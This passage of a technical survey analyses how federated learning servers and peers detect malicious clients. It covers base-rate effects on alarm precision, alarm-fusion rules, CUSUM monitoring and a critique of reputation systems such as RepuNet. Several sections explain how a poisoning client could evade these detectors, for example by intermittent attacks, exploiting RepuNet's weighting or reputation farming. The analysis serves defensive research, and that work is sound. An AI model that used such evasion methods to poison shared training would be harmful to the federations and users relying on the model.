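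A client that lies carefully would defeat the method. It could poison its update and report losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.65 in successive rounds, which look like healthy training. An honest client whose loss jumps from 0.80 to 1.30 after it collects new data would look worse, with a change of 63%. A client that flips labels might not have to lie, since its loss on its own false labels can fall steadily as it trains. The participation record is a useful check because the server keeps it and the client cannot edit it. If a client reports steady progress but the shared model does badly whenever that client takes part, its reports deserve less trust.

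The method also needs changes to work with secure aggregation. The server can read a reported loss without seeing the update, but it cannot reduce one client's weight when it receives only the sum of the updates. It would have to exclude the client from the round or have the protocol apply the weight. Bhaskar and colleagues leave secure aggregation to future work, along with attackers who collude or use Sybil identities.

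Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, consider a harder case, in which every client joins every round and the server sees only the total. Each client can still measure its own effect. It knows its own update $U_i$, so it can subtract this from the new shared model $M$ and test what remains:

$$\text{LOO}(i) = v(M) - v(M - U_i)$$

Here $v$ is the model's performance on test data that all the clients share. Only the client can do this calculation, so a selfish client can report a better score.

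Their alternative, the "Everybody-Else" score, rates each client only on what the others report. With three clients, A, B and C, B removes its own update and reports how well the combination of A and C performs, and C does the same for A and B. A is the only client in both combinations, so the average of the two reports reflects A's update more than anyone else's. Each client also reports how much better the full model is than one built from its update alone. In tests with nine clients, one of which flipped labels, this score ranked the attacker last almost as often as a method with access to every update did.

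A client can no longer raise its own score directly by lying, but it can lower other clients' scores. In one test with six clients, one client's reports accounted for up to 31% of another's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest limiting the effect of a single lying client by taking the median of the reports instead of their sum. They assume that clients do not collude and that nobody controls several identities.

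The score also gives free-riders too much credit. In a worked example, three clients have true contributions of 0, 1 and 2, and the method scores them 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The client that contributed nothing gets a quarter of the total credit because the other clients' reports cannot fully separate its effect from theirs. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this because a free-rider can disguise an empty update with noise anyway.

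Even with honest reporting, an attacker can manipulate a score through the update itself. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) demonstrates attacks on scores that, like these, compare the model with and without a client's update. Attackers raised their own scores, and one with enough information lowered an honest client's score. Raising a score this way often also reduced the shared model's loss, and a server that checked only for damage to the model would miss the attack in those cases.

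## How often are alarms wrong, and does combining them help?

Every detector described so far can flag honest clients. How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of clients that are malicious. Suppose a server monitors the traffic of 1,000 clients, 1% of them malicious. Its test flags 90% of malicious clients but has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning it flags 5% of honest ones. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 malicious clients and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so its precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, is only about 15%.

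If $p$ is the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Because honest clients far outnumber malicious ones, the false positive rate $F$ affects precision much more than the detection rate $D$ does. Detecting all ten malicious clients would raise precision only to 17%, but cutting $F$ to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

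A federated learning server faces the same problem if it tests individual messages. If 1,000 clients each send 1,000 control messages in a round, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 50,000 false alarms, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about ten.

### How the base rate changes the result

A base rate of 1% malicious clients is reasonable when attackers have to break into real devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) uses 1% or less for large federations of phones, because an attacker would have to buy and modify many devices, rent a large botnet or compromise a popular app. It notes that earlier studies of attacks assumed up to 25% of clients were malicious, and studies of defences assumed up to 50%.

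Fake clients can be much more common because they cost less. Mozaffari and colleagues priced them at about $1 each, so an attacker could add 378 to a federation of 3,400 honest clients for about $378 and control 10% of the total.

The traffic test in the example has a precision of 15% at a base rate of 1%, 67% at 10% and 89% at 30%. A detector can therefore look precise in an experiment with 30% malicious clients even if most of its alarms would be false in a large deployment. A false positive rate of 5% is realistic for a published method. With the rates Zhao and colleagues reported for their group tests, about one alarm in six would be correct at a base rate of 1%.

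Repeated testing adds more false alarms. If errors are independent from round to round, the share of honest clients flagged at least once in 20 rounds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

or about 635 of the 990. In practice, errors often persist. A phone with a bad connection may trigger the alarm every time, while a phone with a good connection never does. The total number of false alarms would be the same, but they would fall on fewer clients, who would look increasingly guilty.

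### Requiring both alarms, or accepting either

Suppose the server adds a test of the updates themselves, with 80% detection and a 5% false positive rate, and that the two tests make independent errors. It could act only when both tests raise an alarm, or when either does. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the formulas for each rule:

$$D_{\text{both}} = D_1 D_2, \qquad F_{\text{both}} = F_1 F_2$$

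$$D_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-D_1)(1-D_2), \qquad F_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-F_1)(1-F_2)$$

The results depend on whether the attack changes the client's traffic. A client that floods the server and also sends a bad update might trigger both tests. An ordinary poisoner's traffic looks normal, so the traffic test flags it only 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest client.

| Rule | Detection, both signals disturbed | Precision | Detection, traffic normal | Precision | Honest clients flagged |
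|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic test alone | 90% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Update test alone | 80% | 14% | 80% | 14% | 5% |
| Both alarms | 72% | 74% | 4% | 14% | 0.25% |
| Either alarm | 98% | 9% | 81% | 8% | 9.75% |

Requiring both alarms works very well against an attack that disturbs both signals. Against poisoners with normal traffic, it misses 96% of attackers and is no more precise than the update test alone. The traffic alarm is as likely to flag an honest client as one of these attackers, so requiring it discards 95% of the update alarms, true and false alike. Accepting either alarm raises detection only from 80% to 81% and nearly doubles the number of honest clients flagged.

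Ulvila and Gaffney argue that the choice of rule should depend on the base rate and the cost of each kind of error. Let $C$ be the cost of missing a malicious client divided by the cost of acting against an honest one. The expected cost per client is then

$$(1-p)F + Cp(1-D)$$

When the attack disturbs both signals, requiring both alarms works best if $C$ is 10, using the traffic test alone works best if $C$ is 40, and accepting either alarm works best if $C$ is 100. When the poisoner's traffic is normal, the update test alone works best at all three values, and requiring both alarms is never the best option at any value of $C$.

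### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result points to a malicious client. It is the probability of the result if the client is malicious, divided by its probability if the client is honest. When the attack disturbs traffic, a traffic alarm has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which is evidence of honesty. For the update test, the ratios are 16 for an alarm and 0.21 for no alarm.

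The server starts with the odds that a client is malicious, here 1 to 99, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio for each result. If both alarms go off, their ratios multiply to 18 × 16 = 288, so the odds become 288 to 99, a probability of 74%. If the attack leaves traffic normal, a traffic alarm has a ratio of 0.05/0.05 = 1 and does not change the odds.

| Result | Ratio, both signals disturbed | Probability malicious | Ratio, traffic normal | Probability malicious |
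|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarms | 288 | 74% | 16 | 14% |
| Traffic alarm only | 3.8 | 3.7% | 0.21 | 0.2% |
| Update alarm only | 1.7 | 1.7% | 16 | 14% |
| No alarm | 0.02 | 0.02% | 0.21 | 0.2% |

In the "update alarm only" case, a server that assumes every attack disturbs traffic counts normal traffic as evidence of honesty and puts the probability that the client is malicious at 1.7%. If poisoning leaves traffic normal, that assumption is wrong and the correct probability is 14%, about eight times as high.

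Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, show that ranking results by likelihood ratio gives the best available trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Even two tests allow 16 rules for turning their results into a decision, including the "both" and "either" rules.

Gu and colleagues tested the idea with three intrusion detectors on 30 minutes of Georgia Tech web traffic to which they had added attacks. An alarm from PAYL alone was stronger evidence of an attack than simultaneous alarms from the other two detectors, so a majority vote would have ranked these two cases in the wrong order.

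### When both tests make the same mistake

The 74% precision of the "both" rule holds only if the two alarms' errors are independent. In federated learning, one innocent cause can trigger both alarms. A phone with very few training examples finishes suspiciously fast, and the small sample may also make its update look odd. In asynchronous training, a slow client triggers a timing alarm, and its stale update may also point in an unusual direction.

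If both tests have a false positive rate of $F$ and their errors on honest clients have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of honest clients that trigger both alarms is

$$F^2 + \rho F(1-F)$$

With $F$ at 5% and no correlation, both tests flag 0.25% of honest clients, or between two and three of the 990. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 0.73%, or about seven clients, and lowers precision from 74% to 50%. A correlation of 0.3 lowers precision to 30%. If the two tests always flag the same honest clients, precision is 13%, slightly worse than with the traffic test alone, because the rule still misses some attackers.

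The method that Gu and colleagues describe does not require the results to be independent. Instead of multiplying separate ratios, an operator can run the federation without attackers and count how often honest clients produce each combination of results. Estimating how often attackers produce each combination is harder because it requires realistic simulated attacks, and real attackers may behave differently.

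### Tying each signal to an attack

The server should therefore use each signal only for the attacks that affect it. A high message count is evidence of flooding, and the server can limit the client's messages without waiting for the update test to flag the client too. A reply that arrives too soon is evidence that the client skipped training. Two active sessions under one credential suggest that the credential was stolen. None of these signals indicates label flipping, so the server should not dismiss an alarm from an update test because they are absent.

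Each separate test still adds false alarms. Four independent tests with false positive rates of 5% would together flag 19% of honest clients. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each test needs a rate of about 1.3%, which means stricter thresholds and more missed attackers. An operator should therefore leave out any test that doesn't target a specific attack.

### What counts as normal

Most traffic tests look for departures from normal behaviour, so the server has to decide what is normal for each client. One option is to compare the client with its own past behaviour. If a hospital usually replies in 46 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the server might flag replies that take less than 40 or more than 52 seconds. This rule does not flag a client for being consistently slow, and it can detect a sudden change after a break-in.

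*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) applies a similar idea to updates. Its method compares each update with the last global model and with the same client's updates that passed earlier checks, then removes clients that fall more than three standard deviations from the mean.

A baseline built from a client's own past behaviour cannot reveal a client that was malicious from the start, which is how Kuehne-Schlinkert's attacker escaped detection. An attacker can also change its behaviour so gradually that the baseline moves with it.

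The baseline can also become outdated. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this problem for clients that check whether the server has manipulated the model. A client that has missed several rounds compares the new model with an old one, so ordinary training progress can look like an attack. A server would have the same difficulty evaluating a phone that last participated two months ago.

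The server can also compare a client with similar clients, such as phones of the same model with about the same amount of data. This works for new clients and allows for changes that affect everyone, such as a software update that slows training. But some honest clients have no close match, and a malicious client can join a slower group by lying about its hardware. Fake clients can also outnumber honest ones in a small group. If an attacker contributes 15 of the 20 phones of a rare model, those 15 determine what counts as normal, and the five honest phones look unusual.

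*GShield* (2025) learns a shared baseline for updates during an initial phase that it treats as trustworthy, by grouping updates by direction and learning how much honest ones vary. It then excludes updates that do not fit the baseline. If an attacker takes part in the initial phase, its behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

### Adding up evidence over rounds

Repeated alarms can be strong evidence even though a single alarm is weak. Suppose the server in the first example acts only after a client triggers the traffic alarm in at least 5 of 20 rounds. If errors are independent across rounds, this rule flags only 0.26% of honest clients, or two or three of the 990. If the malicious clients attack in all 20 rounds, it also flags almost all of them, so about 80% of the flagged clients are malicious.

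A cumulative sum test, known as CUSUM, does not have to wait for a fixed number of rounds. It keeps a running total for each client:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

Here $Z_t$ measures how unusual the client was in round $t$, and averages zero for an honest client. The allowance $k$ pulls the total $S_t$ back towards zero, so occasional random deviations fade while small deviations in the same direction add up. The server raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $H$.

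In *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023) used this test on updates. Their server spent 50 attack-free rounds learning the main directions in which honest updates vary. It then measured how much of each new update lay outside those directions and ranked the clients by the result. If all clients are honest and draw their data from the same distribution, every ranking is equally likely, so the server can calculate a threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate without knowing how the updates are distributed.

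In one configuration, $k$ was 0.25 and the threshold $H$ was 3.28. A client that ranks most unusual of five scores about 1.4 on average, so its total grows by about 1.15 per round and passes $H$ after about three rounds.

In a simulation with five clients training on handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues set the threshold to give one false alarm every 30 rounds on average. The test detected an attacker after four to five rounds, even when the attacker had flipped only 1 label in 250. When they applied the same test to the size of the updates, it took about eight rounds to detect poisoned data and 21 to 22 to detect noise added directly to the model.

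One false alarm every 30 rounds is frequent for a long training run, and a stricter threshold would slow detection. An attacker can also spread out its attacks. With the settings above, a client that ranks highest in one round out of six and behaves normally in the others scores about 0.23 per round on average. This is below the allowance of 0.25, so the client's total does not tend to grow.

Honest clients that differ from the rest are a bigger problem, because a cumulative test adds up a persistent innocent difference just as quickly as a persistent attack. If the server ranked response times in this way, a phone that was always the slowest of five would trigger the alarm after about three rounds. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires similar clients.

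*TrustFed* (2023) also accumulates evidence, by updating the probability of every possible combination of honest and malicious clients. Once one combination is likely enough, the server audits the clients labelled malicious in that combination. Five clients have 32 possible combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so the full calculation is impractical for a large federation. *TrustFed* also assumes that clients rarely switch between honest and malicious behaviour.

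Reputation scores can be slow to expose attackers. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025) simulated 85 honest and 15 malicious participants. The two groups' reputations grew equally until the eighth round, when the system identified 12 of the attackers. Some later regained their reputation by imitating participants that contributed a lot.

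### Bias against slow clients

An overall false positive rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that 10% of 990 honest clients have poor connections, and that the traffic test flags 32% of them but only 2% of the others. The overall rate is 5%, but about 32 of the 50 false alarms come from the 99 clients with poor connections.

Reputation systems can make false alarms worse. In *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) point out that low battery power or fast movement can lead an honest device to send a poor update. Their system nevertheless records unreliable updates as negative events and chooses future participants by reputation, so a device with a weak battery could stop being chosen without doing anything wrong. Younesi and colleagues criticise fixed rules that permanently exclude clients with temporary network problems, but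 their FLARE reputation system lowers a client's score if its response times vary.

Excluding slow clients also harms the model if they have data that others lack, just as blocking a few useful clients did in Severi and colleagues' attack. A false alarm about a phone with common data does much less harm than one about the only clients that use a minority language.

Operators should measure false positive rates separately for each region, device type and connection type. They can then set each group's threshold so that the rates are similar. But a looser threshold for slow clients gives attackers a reason to imitate them, so the server should restrict clients for being slow only where lateness itself does harm.

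### Framing an honest client

An attacker can exploit a strict timing rule by delaying someone else's traffic. If a server excludes any client that replies late in three consecutive rounds, an attacker who controls a router could get a hospital removed by holding back its updates for three rounds. Severi and colleagues' attacker had to keep blocking its targets for the rest of training. Automatic exclusion would let the attacker stop after three rounds, leaving less interference to notice.

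The hospital could sign a timestamp when it finishes training and starts its upload. A long gap between the timestamp and the update's arrival would suggest a network problem, but a malicious client can sign a false time. Asking the hospital to reply through a different network would give stronger evidence. If its replies then arrive on time, the original route probably caused the delay.

False reports can frame a client too. *PoCQ* (2026) describes "bad-mouthing" in decentralised federations, where colluding validators vote against valid updates from honest participants.

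Some honest clients may look malicious because they are testing the server. In *Poison to Detect* (2025), clients flip labels or insert a backdoor, then look for the effect in the model they get back to check whether the server is secretly tailoring it to their data. A server with robust aggregation could mistake this for an attack and exclude them.

### Graduated responses

Since most single alarms are false, the server's first response should do little harm to an honest client. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that in computer networks with few hackers, acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It therefore proposes policies based on waiting before responding. A federated learning server can use the wait to collect evidence from more rounds.

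The right response also depends on how much harm it would do if the client were honest. Acting is worthwhile when the odds that a client is malicious exceed the harm of acting against an honest client divided by the harm of leaving a malicious one alone. If an unnecessary login check does one fiftieth as much harm as the check could prevent, it is worthwhile once the probability that the client is malicious exceeds about 2%. If excluding an honest client does as much harm as keeping a malicious one, exclusion is worthwhile only when that probability is above 50%.

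| Response | Suitable evidence | Effect on an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any single alarm | Almost none, though the records reduce privacy |
| Re-authenticate | A changed TLS fingerprint, or two sessions under one credential | A short interruption |
| Down-weight | Repeated alarms from an update test | Less influence on the model |
| Quarantine | Strong evidence of a specific attack | No influence until a review is complete |
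| Exclude | A confirmed attack, or a failed review | Loss of its place in the federation |

Re-authentication is useful only for checking a client's identity, and only if the server asks for something that a thief with a copied key lacks. If the operator confirms a theft, it should cancel the stolen key and issue a new one rather than expel the hospital whose key was stolen.

Down-weighting limits the harm from a wrong decision, because the model still learns something from the client. An attacker can offset a lower weight by sending a larger update, so the server also needs to cap update sizes.

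In quarantine, the client continues to train, but the server keeps its updates out of the shared model. If the server can read the updates, it can test them on a separate copy of the model. The client should not learn that it is in quarantine, since an attacker that knows could behave well until the review ends. Quarantine and reduced weights should expire unless new evidence appears, so that a phone with a week of bad reception can participate fully again.

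## How do peers score each other on traffic and updates together?

Decentralised federated learning has no server to collect alarms about every client and choose a response, so each peer has to judge its neighbours from the models and messages it receives. In RepuNet, a peer gives each neighbour a reputation score that combines two measurements of the neighbour's model with two of the neighbour's traffic. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues designed RepuNet to counter model poisoning, delay attacks and flooding. A node has to read its neighbours' models to compute the score, so the design does not work under secure aggregation.

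### Four measurements of a neighbour

In every round, a node gives each neighbour four scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means normal behaviour.

The similarity score compares the neighbour's model with the node's own, using a weighted average of cosine similarity, Pearson correlation, Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance.

The node uses the parameter-change score to detect abrupt changes in the neighbour's model. It records the fraction of parameters that changed in each round. A new value counts as abnormal if it is more than 5% above the sum of the mean and standard deviation of past values. The further an abnormal value is from the mean, the lower the score.

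The latency score depends on how long after the start of the round the neighbour's model arrives. If this takes time $L$ and the historical average is $\bar{L}$, the score is

$$s_{\text{latency}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le 1.5\,\bar{L} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1+\exp\left(|L-\bar{L}|/\tau\right)} & \text{if } L > 1.5\,\bar{L} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ sets the tolerance for delay. Suppose that the average is 10 seconds and $\tau$ is also 10 seconds. A model that arrives after 15 seconds scores 1, one that arrives after 16 seconds scores 0.35, and one that arrives after 30 seconds scores 0.12. The sudden drop at 15 seconds occurs because the fraction in the formula is always below 0.5. The node softens it by averaging the new score with earlier ones. If no model arrives at all, the node halves the neighbour's previous score.

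The message score looks for flooding. The node compares $m$, the number of messages from the neighbour, with the counts on every link in the previous round. If $P_{25}$ is the 25th percentile of those counts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the relative increase $r$ and the permitted margin $g$ are

$$r = \max\left(\frac{m-P_{25}}{P_{25}},\,0\right), \qquad g = \frac{\sigma+1}{\log(1+P_{25})+1}$$

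If $r$ is greater than $g$, the node multiplies the score by

$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\log(1+r-g)}{\log(1+g)+\varepsilon}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. With $P_{25}$ at 100 messages, $\sigma$ at 20 and natural logarithms, the margin is 3.74, so a neighbour can send about 474 messages without a penalty. Sending 600 multiplies its score by 0.76, and sending 1,000 multiplies it by 0.25. Neighbours that exceed the average count, or that score badly in several rounds, receive further penalties.

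The margin has a weakness, because a flood in one round raises $\sigma$ for the next. If three of ten nodes send 1,000 messages on each link while the others send 100, the standard deviation becomes 412 and the margin rises to 74. The same flood in the next round is then well within the margin. The further penalties may explain why RepuNet still gave flooders low scores in its tests.

### From four scores to one decision

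RepuNet gives the most weight to whichever metrics have moved furthest from their usual values. If $s_j$ is a neighbour's score on metric $j$ and $\mu_j$ is its historical mean, the weights and the combined score are

$$w_j = \frac{|s_j-\mu_j|}{\sum_k |s_k-\mu_k|}, \qquad S = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

A minimum weight keeps every metric in the calculation. If no metric has moved, the node chooses the weights at random.

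The node then averages $S$ with the neighbour's past reputations to get a new reputation $R$. It can also take account of the reputations that other nodes report for the same neighbour:

$$\tilde{R} = \eta R + (1-\eta)\,\bar{R}_{\text{reported}}$$

Here $\bar{R}_{\text{reported}}$ is the mean of the reports, and $\eta$ controls how much the node relies on its own assessment. In a typical configuration, the node discards the neighbour's model if the final reputation is below 0.6, and otherwise includes it with a weight proportional to the reputation. A neighbour below the threshold stays connected and can recover its reputation by behaving normally.

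### A poisoner with normal traffic

Marroqui Penalva and colleagues published a trace of how one node scored a neighbour that began poisoning in round 7.

| Metric | Score, round 6 | Score, round 7 | Score, round 8 | Weight, round 6 | Weight, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model similarity | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Parameters changed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Arrival latency | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
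| Messages | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Both model scores fell sharply, while the traffic scores barely changed. By round 8, the poisoner's latency score was slightly better than before the attack. This is expected because the poisoned model was the same size as an honest one and took no longer to send.

With RepuNet's weights, the combined score in round 8 is

$$0.43(0.36)+0.39(0.29)+0.10(0.94)+0.08(0.87) = 0.43$$

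which is well below the threshold of 0.6. With equal weights, it would be

$$\frac{0.36+0.29+0.94+0.87}{4} = 0.615$$

and the node would accept the poisoned model. The two model scores alone average 0.325. The normal traffic scores almost double that figure when all four metrics count equally, although they contain no evidence that the model is sound. Adding a fifth metric on which the poisoner scored 0.9 would raise the equal-weight average to 0.67.

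In this example, the model metrics need about 53% of the total weight to bring the poisoner below the threshold. RepuNet gave them 82%, which was enough to offset the traffic metrics, which raised the poisoner's score. Nothing in the trace suggests that the traffic metrics helped detect the poisoner.

The node might also have taken more than one round to exclude the poisoner, because reputation depends partly on past scores. If the reputation was 0.85 in round 6 and each new score counts for half, it falls to 0.67 in round 7 and 0.55 in round 8. The node would therefore accept the first poisoned model. Giving past scores more weight makes an honest peer less likely to be excluded after one bad round, but it also lets a poisoner take part for longer.

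### An honest peer with a slow link

The same weighting can exclude an honest peer. Suppose a neighbour has historical scores of 0.83 for similarity, 0.77 for parameters changed, 0.92 for latency and 0.87 for messages. Its connection then deteriorates, and its latency score falls to 0.12 while the other scores stay the same.

Latency is now the only metric that has moved, so it gets all the weight except the minimum reserved for the others. If each of the others gets 0.09, similar to the weights of the unchanged metrics in the trace, the combined score is

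$$0.73(0.12)+0.09(0.83+0.77+0.87) = 0.31$$

The peer's score is lower than the poisoner's 0.43, even though nothing is wrong with the peer's model. With equal weights, the peer would score 0.65 and stay in the federation.

RepuNet would give a delay attacker with the same arrival times the same score. Discarding the late model may still be reasonable if it is badly out of date.

The peer's latency may count as normal again even if its connection stays slow. If its historical average was 10 seconds over six rounds and every new arrival takes 30 seconds, the average reaches 20 seconds after six slow rounds. The limit is then 30 seconds, which the peer meets. A delay attacker would benefit from the same adjustment.

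An attacker could also exploit the way RepuNet measures deviation, because a metric gains weight when it improves as well as when it gets worse. Suppose an attacker keeps both of its traffic scores at 0.50, then raises them to 0.95 when it starts poisoning. Its model scores fall as they did in the trace. All four metrics have moved by similar amounts, so they get similar weights, and the combined score is about 0.63. The attacker would pass the threshold because its earlier traffic scores were lower. The published experiments do not test this strategy.

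### What RepuNet's tests found

Marroqui Penalva and colleagues ran federations of 10 to 25 nodes for 20 rounds on Nebula, a platform for emulating decentralised federated learning. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, divided unevenly among the nodes. In most experiments, 30% to 60% of the nodes were malicious. All the nodes ran as separate processes on one machine, so no traffic crossed a real wireless or long-distance link.

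The table gives some of the poisoning results. The F1 scores measure how well the trained model classified images, not how well RepuNet identified attackers.

| Poisoning test | F1 with RepuNet, round 8 | F1 without RepuNet, round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30% malicious, fully connected | 0.680 | 0.361 |
| MNIST, 60% malicious, fully connected | 0.414 | 0.158 |
| MNIST, 30% malicious, random links | 0.674 | 0.323 |
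| CIFAR-10, 30% malicious, attack from round 1 | 0.517 | 0.072 |
| MNIST, 30% malicious, attack every second round | 0.680 | 0.683 |
| MNIST, 30% malicious, attack every third round | 0.688 | 0.683 |

RepuNet appears to help a great deal against continuous poisoning, but the comparison is unfair because it measures the two models at different rounds. When the attack starts in round 7, the model without RepuNet is measured at round 11, after five rounds of poisoning, while the model with RepuNet is measured at round 8, after only two. Some of the difference may come from the three extra rounds.

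The table also does not match the paper's headline F1 scores, which are above 95% for MNIST and about 76% for CIFAR-10. The highest values in the full table are 0.69 and 0.54. The paper does not explain the discrepancy or report how many honest nodes RepuNet excluded. The experiments do not include a version without the traffic metrics, so they do not show whether those metrics help or hurt.

RepuNet made almost no difference against intermittent poisoning, possibly because the attack did little damage, since the undefended model scored 0.683. But Marroqui Penalva and colleagues found that nodes with intermittent or oscillating behaviour could regain influence too quickly, and suggested stricter penalties based on a longer memory.

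The timing of the decision could make this worse. The paper states that a neighbour's reputation determines its influence in the next aggregation, although the paper's outline of a round applies the score immediately. Suppose the score applies in the next round, each new score makes up half of the reputation, and a neighbour poisons every second round, scoring 0.43 when it poisons and 0.85 when it does not. Its reputation would settle into alternating between 0.71 after an honest round and 0.57 after a poisoned one. The node would then accept the neighbour's poisoned models and reject its honest ones, because each decision would use the reputation from the round before.

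#### Delay and flooding

In the delay tests, malicious nodes held models back for 20 to 100 seconds. In two of the settings, the reputations of honest and malicious nodes already differed by more than 0.3 in round 2. Honest nodes' training time stayed stable, while malicious nodes completed fewer rounds. When malicious nodes delayed their models only every second, third or fourth round, they regained some reputation in the rounds between.

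These delays were obvious because even the shortest was longer than a normal round. Without an attack, training took 5 minutes, or about 15 seconds per round. An attacker that made its models arrive 40% later than average would still get a perfect latency score. RepuNet increased training time without an attack from 5 to 5.7 minutes.

In the flooding tests that began in round 7, attackers' reputations fell from about 0.98 to between 0.38 and 0.48, while honest nodes stayed around 0.80. When flooding started in round 1, the attackers' average reputation in round 6 was between 0.27 and 0.39, and the honest average was above 0.93. These tests are the clearest case for including a traffic metric, because a flooder can send a good model. Excluding that model does not stop the flooder's messages, so a node would also have to limit them or disconnect the flooder to protect the network. Honest nodes'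 average processor use changed by between −9.9% and +15.1% across the tests, with no clear relation to the share of attackers.

As with flooding, attackers recovered some reputation between bursts in the intermittent version. All the reputations are averages, so they do not show whether any honest node fell below 0.6.

### Using latency to choose peers

A slow peer can be a poor choice for the next round without being malicious. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, treat latency this way. Their decentralised system uses latency to choose which peers will train, but leaves it out of the calculation of reputation. It ranks each candidate by

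$$s = 0.4\,c + 0.2(1-\ell) + 0.1(1-d) + 0.3\,r$$

where $c$ measures how well its hardware suits the job, $\ell$ is its current load, $d$ is its network latency and $r$ is its reputation. All of these run from 0 to 1. The worst possible latency therefore costs a peer 0.1, the same as a reputation 0.33 lower.

Reputation comes from the peer's updates. At least three other nodes test whether an update improves the model on separate parts of a public set of labelled examples, and the majority decides whether the result is good or bad. The system keeps a running count of good results, $\alpha$, and bad ones, $\beta$, and multiplies both by 0.95 before adding each new result. The reputation is

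$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

It and the size of the peer's dataset together determine the weight of the peer's update. If a slow peer with a good update takes part, its slowness does not reduce this weight.

A peer that behaves badly can still score well in peer selection if its traffic is normal. A poisoner with ideal hardware, no load, no latency and a reputation of 0.4 scores 0.82. An honest peer with a reputation of 0.9 scores 0.54 if its hardware rates 0.3 and its load and latency are both 0.5. The poisoner is therefore more likely to be chosen, although its lower reputation then reduces the weight of its update.

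Jia and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 cloud machines in nine regions, of which 200 were available for training. The network conditions were much more realistic than RepuNet's, although cloud machines have better connections than most phones. In one test, 20% of the training machines were unreliable and sent incorrect gradients 40% of the time. Training rounds succeeded 91.9% of the time with the full ranking and 71.8% with random selection. Ranking by hardware capability alone achieved about 83%, so more than half of the improvement over random selection did not depend on reputation. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of latency.

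Reputations took about 50 rounds to separate, which is longer than any of RepuNet's experiments. Honest machines then scored above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The scores below 0.40 are puzzling, because the formula should give a reputation of about 0.6 to a machine that sends good gradients 60% of the time.

If an attacker behaves well until its reputation reaches 0.9 and every result after that is bad, its reputation takes 12 rounds to fall below 0.5. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it reputation farming.

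### Other ways to combine the signals

Multiplying scores is another way to stop good traffic from making up for a bad update. *FLAI Protocol* (2026) scores a client as the product of its quality, coverage, effort, reputation and $1+\beta P$, where $P$ is its promptness. If $\beta$ is 0.2, a perfectly prompt client scores 20% higher than a late one with the same update. A client whose quality score is zero still scores zero however prompt it is, and a late client loses only the bonus.

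Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, penalize conflicting updates more heavily than late or missing ones. If a node's update is late or missing and does not enter the agreed set for a round, the node keeps 80% of its trust score. After three such rounds, it has 51% left. If the node sends different updates to different peers in the same round (equivocation), its score drops to zero. The difference makes sense because a bad connection can delay a message but cannot produce two conflicting messages with valid signatures.

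Li and colleagues ran this system on a cluster of GPU machines and on Raspberry Pi computers, with 4 to 13 nodes. In a test with ten nodes, uneven clothing-image data and some nodes flipping labels, it reached 68% accuracy. BALANCE, an existing defence in which each node judges updates for itself, averaged 55%. The experiments covered equivocation, label flipping and backdoors, but not deliberate lateness, so they do not show how well the 80% rule works.

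How often a peer shares its model is a less reliable signal. In *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*, by Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, each client records how often a peer answers its requests, how often the peer makes requests, and how often the peer's models pass an outlier check. The client uses these records to decide which peers to request models from and which to send its own model to. The rest of the score is multiplied by the sharing rate, so a peer that never shares scores zero.

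The scheme accounts for limited bandwidth, but a limited connection can still look like selfishness. In the experiments, every client could request eight models per round, while a benign client could send only five, so it could answer at most 62.5% of requests if they were spread evenly. The "selfish" clients could send zero to four. An honest client on a phone with a poor connection might have the same limit, and its peers would give it the same low priority.

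### When peers lie about each other

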